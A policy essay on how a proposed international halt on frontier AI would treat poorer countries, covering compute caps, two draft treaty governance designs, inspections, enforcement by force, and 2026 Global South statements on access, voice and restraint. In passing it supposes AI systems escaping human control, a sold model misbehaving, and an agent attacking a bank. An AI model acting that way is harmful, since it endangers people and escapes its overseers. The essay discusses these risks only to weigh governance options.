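In *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), the South Korean economist Ha-Joon Chang argued that rich countries were using trade rules and loan conditions to keep poorer ones from the policies that had worked for them. He found that Britain and the United States had heavily protected their young industries. American tariffs on manufactured imports averaged around 40 to 50 per cent for much of the time between the Civil War and the Second World War. The book's title comes from the German economist Friedrich List, who wrote in 1841 that countries that had become rich behind tariffs then preached free trade to everyone else.

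The historian Douglas Irwin objected that Chang had looked mainly at countries that succeeded. Other countries protected their industries and stayed poor, and the United States might have grown quickly even without tariffs because of its land, immigrants and large domestic market. If the tariffs did little good, Chang's history still supports a charge of hypocrisy against rich countries, but not the charge that they are holding others back.

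In AI, the argument is strongest against rules that remove the means of catching up. The leading developers trained their models using freely available research and huge amounts of internet text, under few safety regulations. A newcomer who had to license all its data, pass expensive tests and work without access to published methods would find it much harder to catch up. Rules that apply only above a high compute threshold hinder newcomers less. Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of a frontier training run, and a developer far below the threshold would pay nothing.

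A cap without exemptions would bring the leaders down too, unlike the policies Chang criticised. The argument also assumes that the top of the ladder is worth reaching, which advocates of a halt deny. Someone who disagrees with them could use Chang's argument against the cap itself, but would have to show that countries get rich by training frontier models, since using models trained by others might bring most of the benefit.

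### What a differentiated cap could look like

A differentiated compute cap would limit every country but give easier terms to those with little compute. The terms could differ in at least four ways. The figures here are illustrative and do not come from a published proposal.

| What differs | Terms for the leaders | Terms for countries far behind | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Worse, since more capable models become legal |
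| Supply of chips | Replacements only | Room to grow | Slightly worse, since hidden training gets easier |
| Existing closed models | Owners withdraw them or provide access at cost | Ten extra years to comply | Little change if the models are safe |
| Money | Pay for inspections and chips | Receive support | None directly |

If a treaty limited world chip production to the equivalent of a million H100s a year and divided half of them among countries by population, Kenya, with about 0.7 per cent of the world's people, could buy 3,500 a year. Running at half their rated speed, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under a week. But they would cost nearly $110 million at 2025 prices, so the right to buy them might be worth little without financial help.

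Kenya could instead lease its allocation to a foreign cloud company, much as countries could sell spare emission rights under the Kyoto Protocol. It might require the company to put the chips in Nairobi and reserve some of them for local developers. Kenya would gain money and computing power, but the foreign company would still run the operation.

### Whether a catastrophic risk allows exemptions

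The main objection to a differentiated cap is that some dangers are too great to allow anyone easier terms. Christopher Ford, an American arms-control specialist, made this argument about nuclear weapons in *Haves and Have-Nots* (2011). He wrote that nuclear weapons, unlike earlier military technologies, could destroy humanity. He considered the fairness of who has them almost irrelevant compared with that danger, and he regarded an unfair arrangement that prevents catastrophe as "a perfectly good solution".

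The objection is stronger for AI than for climate. Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to the damage, so the world can let a poor country emit more if a rich one emits less. But one uncontrollable AI system could cause a catastrophe, and cuts elsewhere would not compensate for it. American developers would also try to train in Kenya if it could host runs ten times larger than California could, so the treaty would have to assign each run to both the developer's home country and the place where the chips were.

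Algorithmic progress makes a higher ceiling more dangerous over time. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a country with a ceiling ten times higher could legally reach that capability about two years before the others. That lead might be a tolerable risk if the higher ceiling were far below any dangerous level of compute, but nobody knows what that level is.

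Ford's argument is therefore strongest against the first row of the table, weaker against the second, and has little force against the others. Requiring rich countries to pay for inspectors in Nairobi would not legalise any dangerous training run, and neither would requiring an American company to share access to a model it already operates. Ford was defending a treaty whose inequality he thought helped prevent a catastrophe. A government using his argument for an AI treaty would have to show that each unequal term does the same, including those that favour the countries with the most compute.

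## Who would write the rules and who would be inspected

Even if a halt set one ceiling for every country and withdrew every older model above it, somebody would still have to interpret the ceiling, inspect data centres and punish cheating. If a few governments kept those jobs for themselves, a country could support the halt and still object to how they ran it.

### Being invited and having power

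Organisers of AI summits and guidelines often invite participants from the Global South. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, argues that this can change very little. Png uses the phrase "paradox of participation", from development studies, to describe how an institution can include people in the right proportions while the same few members still set the agenda, make the decisions and control the money.

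Png proposes three roles for Southern governments, researchers, companies and campaigners. They would challenge rules that exclude them. They would say what counts as harm, because people who live with a technology's effects know things that officials in Brussels do not. They would also offer other ways of governing, including through blocs such as the Group of 77 and the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members make up two-thirds of the UN. Png adds that governments and their citizens often want different things. In Kenya, for example, two rights organisations challenged the state's digital identity scheme in court.

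The role of interpreting harm is harder to apply to a halt, because nobody has the first-hand knowledge of superintelligence that a content moderator in Nairobi has of what the work does to people. A Kenyan's claim to be heard about superintelligence rests on being in as much danger from it as anyone else.

Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, are more concerned with timing. They want the "Global Majority", their term for marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania, to help create agreements from the start instead of signing them after others have drafted them. They recommend rotating leadership, regional working groups with the power to make decisions, and oversight bodies with fair representation.

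One of their examples is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding international treaty on AI. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in the negotiations, but by July 2025 no Global Majority country had signed. Perhaps the text gave them too little or their governments were slow. Either way, these countries could stay out and carry on as before, which a halt treaty would not allow.

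### Law that grew up with empire

Legal scholars in the school known as Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL) distrust the whole system in which such treaties are written. Png cites Antony Anghie, a leading TWAIL scholar, for the view that colonial-era concepts still shape international law. Effoduh and Mudeyi (2025) apply this approach to AI in *TWAILing AI Governance*, arguing that international law looks neutral but helps to keep global hierarchies in place.

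Their clearest example is the bilateral investment treaty, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. In practice, they argue, such a treaty restrains an African government that wants a data protection law, because the law might reduce a foreign company's profits. Few African technology companies have investments in the United States for such a treaty to protect.

Effoduh and Mudeyi conclude that the Global South seldom makes the rules it follows. They want any UN treaty on AI to redistribute authority, with fair representation in the bodies that set standards. Their account of current rule-making is too broad in places. They describe officials in Brussels, Washington and Beijing as drafting the OECD's AI principles and the EU's AI Act, but China is not an OECD member and did not write the EU's law.

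None of these writers discusses a halt treaty. Anyone who wants to use their work to oppose one has to build the argument from their premises and check it against a treaty's text.

### Two ways to run the same halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published two versions of its draft, with nearly the same limits but very different governance. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website is modelled on a UN agency, while the later paper by Scher and colleagues gives control to two countries.

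| Question | Website version | Paper version |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the governing council? | The UN Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected countries | The United States and China, with room to add others |
| How does it decide? | Usually by majority, without vetoes | By consensus, so either country can block |
| What can other members do? | Cast one vote each in a yearly conference that sets policy and elects the ten | Recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years |
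| Who can amend the treaty? | All members, if none objects | The council alone |
| Who approves a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP? | The treaty's agency | American and Chinese inspectors, who must both agree |
| Who pays? | All members, on a scale based on UN contributions | Council members |

Scher and colleagues argue that the treaty can respond fastest if few governments have to agree to a change, and that no deal would work without both leading powers. They expect other powerful countries to join the council, but they leave its final membership to negotiation.

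Under the website version, Kenya would have a vote, a chance of election to the council and the power to block any amendment. That power would not cover changes to the ceiling on training runs, the number of chips that triggers inspection or the boundaries of banned research, which the council could make by majority vote. For a majority, the five permanent members would need the votes of three of the ten elected members.

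Under the paper version, Kenya would have no vote on any of this, and the council could bind it to an amendment it had opposed. Kenya would at least pay nothing towards the regular budget. Both versions give every member a representative in the division that decides which research to ban.

### One cluster in Nairobi

Suppose the university's 32 H100s were the only cluster in Kenya above the treaty's limit of 16. Both versions would give the government 120 days to register the cluster, listing its location, serial numbers and connections, and require an update every 90 days. The university would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any of the chips. If a chip broke, the university could not throw it away until officials had supervised its destruction.

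The treaty's staff would also continuously monitor how the university used the chips, through cameras, power measurements or on-site inspectors. If they could not rule out forbidden training, the university would have to switch the cluster off.

The university could still train its medical model, at 10²¹ FLOP, without approval, but it would need approval for a larger language model of 10²³ FLOP, which would take the cluster about ten weeks at half its rated speed. Under the website version, the university could start if the agency did not reply within 30 days, unless the agency asked for more time. Under the paper version, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be in Nairobi and approve the run in writing.

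The same rule would restrain American companies too, because it would let a Chinese inspector stop a run in California, but no Kenyan inspector could stop a run anywhere. The paper version also requires the treaty's staff to pass everything they learn to Washington and Beijing. Under the website version, the agency would keep the details of a declared run confidential unless it found a violation.

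A country with no cluster above 16 H100s would not be subject to the register or the continuous checks. It would still have to watch for large chip purchases and set up an agency to enforce the research ban, which could burden a small civil service. International officials could interview its AI researchers. In the paper version, those officials would be American and Chinese, though the researcher's own government could supervise the interview.

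### Who can demand an inspection

Any member could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site where it suspects cheating. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours and accept up to 20 such visits a year. Under the website version, a majority of the council could send inspectors to a site in Texas or Nairobi. Under the paper version, the United States and China would both have to agree, so either could block a challenge inspection of its own sites, while Kenya could not.

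Both versions depend heavily on national intelligence, including satellites, intercepted signals and cyber operations. Members promise not to interfere with one another's monitoring or hide forbidden work from it. A country with few satellites would mostly be agreeing to let others monitor it.

The whistleblower protections would help such a country more. Members would have to offer asylum to people who report violations, and could not enforce contracts that silence them. An engineer at an American company could take evidence of an illegal training run to the treaty's staff or to any member government, including Kenya's. That would give a small state some way to learn what the leaders were doing, though under the paper's version of the treaty it would have to bring the evidence to a council the leaders controlled.

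### Countries that stay out

A government that refused to join would find it very hard to buy AI chips. Under the draft, members would refuse these sales by default, and sales of other advanced chips to non-members would need authorisation. The draft defines advanced chips as those made with a 28-nanometre process or finer, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Non-members could still rent monitored AI chips in member countries, but Scher and colleagues mention banning this as a possible further step.

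The draft would also let a member use force if it had credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence or was about to. The member could sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would normally have to try sanctions, visa bans and the UN Security Council first, but it could skip them in an emergency. It could not annex territory or try to change the government, and it would have to explain publicly what it had attacked and when it would stop.

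The definition of superintelligence development makes this power broader than it sounds. Both versions presume that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. That presumption would cover a non-member that trained an ordinary chatbot with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the estimated compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. An attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the attacking government would be the first to judge whether it was.

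The drafters rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. Members could agree among themselves not to treat such a strike as aggression, but they could not waive the rights of a country that had never joined, because a treaty does not ordinarily bind non-members.

A country with hardly any compute would be an unlikely target for airstrikes. Its main risk would come from hosting other people's compute. If a foreign company broke the rules in a data centre outside Nairobi, an airstrike on the data centre would hit Kenya.

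### The argument from consent

The objection has three premises. Rules that restrict a country are legitimate only if it has consented to them. Countries outside the treaty would not have consented, and some of those inside would have joined mainly to keep their supply of chips. Only a few governments have the intelligence services and armed forces to enforce the rules. It follows that a few countries would rule the rest, even if the ceiling on training runs were the same everywhere.

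International law treats a treaty as void if one side obtained it by threatening unlawful force, but generally not if the pressure was economic. By that standard, if Kenya joined an AI treaty to keep buying chips, it would have consented. Scholars of Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL) could answer that this standard favors countries that can withhold chips.

Taiwan would be an even harder case. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound without becoming a member, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan would then have no vote in the body that oversaw its factories, while China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, would have a veto.

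The premise about consent also counts against the objectors. A government that built a system capable of killing everyone would impose that risk on Kenya without asking. If consent matters, Kenya's complaint against the builder is at least as serious as the builder's complaint against inspectors. The argument therefore cannot establish that non-members have a right to be left alone, but it better supports a concern about who decides that the danger is real.

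Most of the evidence would come from the intelligence agencies of a few countries. Scher and colleagues cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, after Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors, as a precedent for enforcement. The 2003 invasion is a worse precedent for their case, because the American and British governments said that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and searchers found no stockpiles.

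### Treaties that began with a few powers

Defenders of a two-power halt can point out that arms control has often started with only a few countries. Five countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, began with the United States and the Soviet Union. But because these treaties limited the signatories' own ships and missiles, they are good precedents for the United States and China agreeing to restrain themselves without consulting Kenya, and much weaker ones for the two of them setting limits for Kenya.

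The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer comparison because it was meant for every country. A committee of eighteen countries, including Brazil, Ethiopia, India, Mexico and Nigeria, negotiated it. Scher and colleagues say their council emulates the board that oversees nuclear inspections, but that board has 35 members from every region.

A better defence is that a halt would send most of the inspectors to the countries leading in AI, because most other countries would have few chip clusters to register. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, puts the strictest inspections on countries without nuclear weapons.

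Both versions make an exception for data centres that matter to national security, allowing gentler methods there, and the paper mentions less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues accept that other countries may think this unfair. Most of the largest military and intelligence data centres presumably belong to the same few powers that would run the treaty.

### The race as the alternative

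Rejecting a treaty would not give small states control over AI either. Vashistha (2026) argues in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. The essay, as reported in Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026), cites estimates that the United States received 72 per cent of new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026 and China 10 per cent. It also cites a study of more than 10,000 researchers who published at a leading AI conference in 2025, which found that three quarters worked for employers in those two countries.

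Schools, hospitals and government offices around the world use AI systems, but people in the two leading countries, the United States and China, largely decide which languages those systems handle well and how much testing is enough. If the AI race ended in a catastrophe, it would affect everyone. Other governments are also not included in the talks between the two countries. In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) expected President Trump and President Xi to continue those talks in Shenzhen in November.

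The race gives some countries bargaining power. Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026) describes "swing countries" that deal with both the American and the Chinese AI blocs. Kazakhstan is benefiting from investment by both, although the article calls its position very precarious. A council on which the United States and China made every decision jointly could end that bargaining power. If the United States refused a country chipmaking equipment, the country could not get it from China instead, because both would have to approve the sale.

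That bargaining power may not last. AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) reports that experts think countries may soon be unable to choose freely between the two. Playing the US and China against each other also cannot stop either from building something dangerous, even if it wins a country a data centre. A small state that took the danger seriously could reasonably prefer even the two-power halt to an unlimited race, though it would still have good reason to ask for the website version first.

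### What the design would have to change

The power to change the limits matters most. A country that joins when the ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP has agreed to that number, but under the paper's version two governments could later lower it to 10²³. American and Chinese companies would lose little if they kept their much larger existing models, while a country planning its first training run, at 5 × 10²³ FLOP, would have to cancel it. The two governments deciding on the change would therefore have less to lose than almost anyone else.

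The limits could be changed quickly without this arrangement, because in both versions the head of the treaty's staff can change them immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. That would leave time for a wider vote on whether to make the change permanent.

The paper version asks the council to judge after an attack whether it was justified, but the council acts by consensus, so the United States could block a finding against itself. The website version lets a majority of fifteen decide and report to all the members. Even that judgement might come too late for the country that was bombed. Requiring a vote before any non-emergency attack would answer more of the objection.

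Inspection could stay unequal in some respects without much harm. The United States and China will probably insist on checking each other with their own people, since neither would trust an international agency with its survival. They do not need to send their own inspectors to a university in Nairobi, where the agency's staff could approve training runs. Permanent seats on the council would also be tolerable without a veto, because other countries could still outvote the members that hold them.

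The United States and China might refuse to join a treaty in which they could lose a vote on their own security. One compromise would be to require that both countries and a majority of the other members agree to any permanent change to the limits. Neither country could then be outvoted, and the two together could not tighten the rules for everyone else. But the other members might block a reduction that was needed, and the old ceiling would then return after 30 days. Washington and Beijing could still impose the lower ceiling on their own companies, which own most of the chips.

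## What governments and organisations in the Global South have said about slowing AI

In 2026, governments and organisations in the Global South disagreed about slowing AI, although anyone who thinks that limits on AI are colonial would expect them to oppose it. The main official statements contained requests for more access to AI and a say in its rules, but no position on slowing it down. Some campaigners called for an immediate stop to the most advanced systems. China, a middle-income country with its own frontier developers, attacked the American companies' call for slower development.

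### Three demands

The statements often merge three demands: access (being able to use, adapt or build AI), voice (taking part in writing the rules) and restraint (slowing or stopping the development of the most capable systems).

Suppose a hospital in Kinshasa uses an American company's model to translate medical notes. The hospital would have better access if the company cut the price or if the hospital could run a similar model on its own computers. The Congolese government would have more voice if its officials helped decide which safety tests the model had to pass. Restraint would prevent the company from training a more powerful successor.

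Each of these changes can happen without the other two, and they can conflict. A worldwide ban on selling frontier models might take away the hospital's translator, even if the Congolese government had voted for it.

### Access

Governments agreed most widely on access to AI. Ninety countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration from India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, according to India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). They agreed that affordable access to AI resources was critical for all countries to develop and use AI, and took note of a voluntary charter to promote that access.

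On safety, the New Delhi Declaration refers to voluntary industry measures, technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks. It sets no limit on training runs, chips or capabilities. According to Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), the week produced more investment than binding commitments. The United States, China and Russia all endorsed the text, which suggests that it required little of them.

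The declaration is also a poor guide to opinion in the Global South. Only twelve of Africa's 54 countries endorsed it, and South Africa and Nigeria were not among them. They may have not endorsed it for reasons unrelated to its content.

At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for these countries. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) lists seven priorities. They include control over national data, finance for infrastructure, compulsory sharing of technology and a real part in setting standards, but not slowing frontier AI.

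The South Centre complained of extraction in April, in *SC Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). It said that developers had trained models on developing countries' data while the people who produced the data received little or no benefit, and it proposed sharing the benefits as a remedy. A country that expects a share of the income from AI has some reason to want that income to grow, so this version of the complaint gives little support to a halt.

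Compulsory technology transfer would also conflict with the draft halt treaty's limits on sharing research and selling chipmaking equipment. A ceiling on the largest training runs alone would conflict less with such transfer, because richer countries could still share the methods and machines used for smaller runs.

How much these countries would lose under a limit depends partly on whether they need frontier models. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said in a November brief that countries could use existing systems, adapt open-weight models or build narrower ones for particular tasks. The panel considered the economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models uncertain, and wanted effective guardrails on those models before and during deployment. If the panel is right, a poor country could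 get much of what it wants from AI without the next generation of frontier models.

Forecasts of AI's benefits to developing countries vary widely. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report, cites the World Bank's view that AI could bring these countries a century of development in a decade if they closed gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. It also cites an IMF estimate that AI could enlarge sub-Saharan Africa's economy by about 4 per cent over the next decade, which is less than half a percentage point a year. A government that accepted the World Bank's view would risk far more by agreeing to a delay than one that accepted the IMF's estimate, unless existing models could deliver most of the gains.

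In some countries, electricity is a more immediate obstacle than any treaty. Kenya suspended a billion-dollar data centre in May because it would have used a third of the country's generating capacity, according to *Who Writes AI’s Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, an article from the South African Institute of International Affairs.

Some speakers from developing economies worry about regulation that comes too early. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told a conference in Shanghai in July that countries first had to be able to seize technological opportunities and take part in the AI economy (Chen, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, 2026). This is a good argument against heavy duties on small developers, but a weak one against a cap that only the largest American and Chinese companies could reach.

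### A voice in the rules

On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France called the meeting, and its foreign minister chaired it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". As Dunya News reported, she said they should not simply receive norms they had too little part in creating. She also warned against repeating the economic imbalances of previous decades.

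Wagner's objection is about who makes the rules, so we can't infer from it whether she would want strict ones. She could accept a treaty that halted frontier AI if Congo had helped to write it, and might still object to a mild voluntary code that a few rich countries had drafted alone.

Khalilur Rahman, the foreign minister of Bangladesh, chaired the General Assembly's debate that month. He asked who designs AI, who benefits from it, who bears the risks and who is accountable for harm. He noted that 128 delegations had raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The count reflects attention to AI, but a delegation could have raised it to ask for data centres or for a ban on autonomous weapons.

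The same week, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, chaired a meeting of Global South countries in New York. His message, as reported in the headline of Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026), was about distribution, a demand India could press whether frontier development sped up or slowed down.

The experts and company heads who addressed the Security Council also wanted international rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring AI capabilities and risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist and co-chair of the UN panel, named the concentration of power as one of three major threats, along with misuse and loss of control. Common standards alone would not address Wagner's concern, because a handful of companies and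 governments could still write the tests.

Countries without frontier companies have few places to press for a role in AI diplomacy. The Center on International Cooperation describes three levels of this diplomacy: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow arrangement between the United States and China on AI incidents, and UN processes open to everyone. In one such coalition, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of frontier models and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

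The UN route is the most inclusive, but the United States resists it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". If the United States keeps to that position, Congo could gain an equal place in UN talks that have no power over most frontier AI developers.

A country that gets to help write AI rules also needs the expertise to do it. South Africa had been one of the strongest advocates of giving developing countries that role, but in April it withdrew its draft national AI policy because at least six of the 67 academic references were fabricated. SAIIA reports that the responsible department had used generative AI to draft the policy and had not verified the results.

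SAIIA argues that authority comes from ownership, so African and other countries will keep taking rules from abroad until they own more of the infrastructure. Ownership helps, but the European Union is evidence that it is not the only source of power. European companies run few of the world's AI data centres, yet the EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers that want to sell in Europe. Countries that negotiated access to their markets together might gain some of the same influence without first building many data centres of their own.

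### Bans on particular uses

The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, the two civil-society coalitions that made the 90 per cent claim about data-centre capacity, use much of the academic critics' language. In their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (3 July 2026), they wrote that AI innovation "has consolidated the neocolonial structures of development". They objected to devalued labour, the burden on the South's minerals, land, energy and water, and dependence on infrastructure that communities do not control.

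The coalitions' full text, which CIPESA published as a member of the Alliance, calls for a worldwide moratorium on selling or using AI that seriously endangers human rights. Its examples include autonomous weapons, spyware, social scoring and software that identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits. A cap on training runs would do little to stop these systems. The coalitions did not ask for a limit on frontier AI, and their moratorium would not do much to prevent a company from training a larger chatbot.

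The coalitions also asked for more compute through a global public facility, a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory. It would have a central hub and a network of research centres that innovators in developing countries could use. The coalitions apply the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities to ask for global commitments to pay for locally led AI infrastructure in the South. They do not use it to propose a higher training ceiling for poorer countries.

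Some of their demands could support restraint. The coalitions want innovation to follow the precautionary principle, which broadly means acting against a serious danger before it is fully proven. In its earlier submission, the Global Digital Justice Forum called for a precautionary approach to both AI development and deployment, backed by binding standards. The Alliance asked for red lines on development and deployment, according to Derechos Digitales' *Global South Alliance written submission to the UN Global Dialogue* (2026).

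The coalitions did not call for a halt in the July statement, though someone who considered superintelligence a serious danger could extend their demands to one. The Alliance's more detailed proposals, in *GSA inputs to the UNGD* (2026), are about deployment. The Alliance asked for money so that institutions in developing countries could test AI systems before anyone used them in areas such as welfare, health, migration and policing.

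### A call to stop frontier AI

A wider group of campaigners went further on 29 September, calling for an immediate moratorium on the development, deployment and sale of frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). They defined frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm to humans.

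Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian media freedom organisation, signed the call with other members of IFEX, an international network of free-expression groups. It published the text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). The total combines Southern and Northern signatories, so it does not show how much support the call has in the Global South.

The signatories asked governments to start negotiating a binding agreement, companies to stop work on frontier models and investors to pause their funding. The moratorium would last until five conditions were in place:

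- Independent assessors certify models before release against international safety and human rights standards, and check that operators can contain them and shut them down.
- Companies disclose what they spend on development and on safety, along with serious incidents, known risks and failed tests.
- Companies prevent and repair human rights and environmental harm throughout the AI supply chain, with civil and criminal liability for firms and their executives.
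- Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including self-improvement that could outrun efforts to contain it.
- Governments impose strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

The call complicates Gupta and Reddie's argument that Northern institutions have defined AI safety around existential risk at the expense of harms people already face. Its signatories cite experts' warnings of an existential threat alongside fraud, surveillance, weapons and the loss of entry-level jobs, and treat them all as reasons to stop the same companies.

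Their moratorium is also less open than the draft halt treaty to the charge of freezing the leaders' advantage. The treaty would let owners keep their old models, but the moratorium covers deployment and sale, so companies would have to withdraw any existing model that met its definition. This would remove more of that advantage but could be harder on users, such as the hospital in Kinshasa. The definition includes no FLOP count or capability test, so the hospital could not tell in advance whether it would lose its translator.

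None of the five conditions requires anyone to provide compute or affordable models to poorer countries. The largest companies might also pass the tests most easily, as with OpenAI's proposed limits. A government that wanted both restraint and access would have to negotiate for access separately.

### An Indian case for acting on superintelligence

In *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), a Business Standard column published on the eve of Gandhi's birthday, Ajay Kumar argued that India could not be a bystander to superintelligence. Ahimsa is the principle of non-violence, and Kumar wrote that few acts could be more violent than the extinction of humanity. He described two dangers, superintelligence itself and its concentration in two countries, and thought neither the United States nor China was likely to slow down alone.

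Kumar proposed that India consider rules based on capability thresholds. As a system gained abilities or autonomy, its developer would face stricter requirements for testing, oversight and deployment, much as laboratories need stronger precautions for more dangerous pathogens. He thought the EU's AI Act relied too heavily on how people use a system, because a customer-service program, for example, might learn to find errors in a company's organisation and correct them on its own.

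Unlike compute caps, capability thresholds would not weaken as algorithms improved. But they would depend on reliable tests, and a developer might discover only after training a model that it was dangerous.

India has no frontier model, as Kumar acknowledged, so an Indian limit on development would initially restrain almost no one. Rules on deployment could have more effect because foreign companies want to sell to India's 1.45 billion people. Kumar also wanted India to organise countries outside the US–China axis to share information, verify compliance and press the two powers to accept common principles. He did not call for a halt, and thought AI's advance was unlikely to stop.

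### When the argument also serves an industry

China's response to the American call to slow AI shows that a complaint about domination can be both sincere and commercially useful. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) traces the phrase in its headline to a commentary from the state-run Global Times. The News International's *China state media slams Anthropic’s AI slowdown call as ‘Cold War’ strategy* (2026) also attributes the Cold War charge to state media. The commerce ministry instead called Amodei's September essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI".

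Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would hamper global AI governance, and called for "open and inclusive development of AI" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026).

The Chinese government had a specific reason to object, because Amodei had asked Washington in the same essay not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment. The Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) describes the foreign ministry's remarks as a reaction to his attempt to curb China's AI as part of a wider argument for a slowdown. The complaint is strong against a plan that lets American companies set their own pace while the US government restricts China's hardware, but it would be much weaker against a cap that both governments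 had negotiated and that bound both.

Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. That competition also gives Chinese companies an interest in keeping their chip supply and foreign customers. Chen reported that at the Shanghai conference in July, China offered the Global South training and infrastructure while seeking more influence over AI governance. That month, 29 countries, including Brazil, Russia and South Africa, founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a Chinese initiative based in Shanghai.

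Countries that join such efforts may get more secure access to AI. SAIIA notes that Malaysia built its national AI programme on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that the US government cannot switch off weights that a country has already downloaded. But it adds that Chinese companies have begun to hold back their best systems. Chinese officials who call American restrictions hegemonic ought to explain why poorer countries should accept being denied those systems.

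The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance criticised American and Chinese corporations together. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, took a more favourable view of Beijing, contrasting American deregulation with a Chinese vision of equal rights and shared benefits. Lean also cited an analysis in which American chatbots received 93 per cent of visits to the major platforms in August 2025 and Chinese ones about 6 per cent. Chinese companies had a good deal to gain from a more open market because their share was so small.

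India's language of inclusion also serves an industrial purpose. Fortune's headline credited the New Delhi summit with a $200 billion boost, and a government courting investors has reason to talk about access and leave out limits. American companies have a similar interest. At a November summit in Barbados, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South, where his company sells cloud services. These interests make it unsafe to treat a government's call for more AI as a neutral report of what its people need, though they do not prove that wider access is a bad idea.

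### Restraint and access together

Barbados and the United Nations held that AI safety summit in Bridgetown on 23 November. Participants made two requests that earlier statements had mostly made separately. They urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of compute through shared regional pools of chips.

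According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems could not protect its people. She therefore considered safety and inclusion inseparable. Her position differs from the view that poor countries should get the technology first and worry about safety later.

allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that an interviewer asked Mottley whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier company's models in an emergency. She said yes, and wanted it to be a condition of the sale. Ahmad had objected that foreign suppliers could end a country's access to AI, whereas Mottley wanted the buyer to be able to end it. Her switch would help if a model sold in Barbados began to misbehave. It would not stop an agent running in California from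 attacking a Barbadian bank, which is one reason a small state might also want restraint at the source.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Taken literally, this would require developers to stop whenever safety work fell behind. But he also said the aim was not to stop innovation. The framework he asked governments to develop within a year consists of shared safeguards, testing, transparency and independent oversight, and does not include a cap.

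The table compares what each group asked for.

| Statement | Access | Voice | Restraint on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Declaration | Main subject, through voluntary schemes | General cooperation | No limit |
| South Centre | Finance and compulsory technology transfer | Equal voice in policies and standards | No limit |
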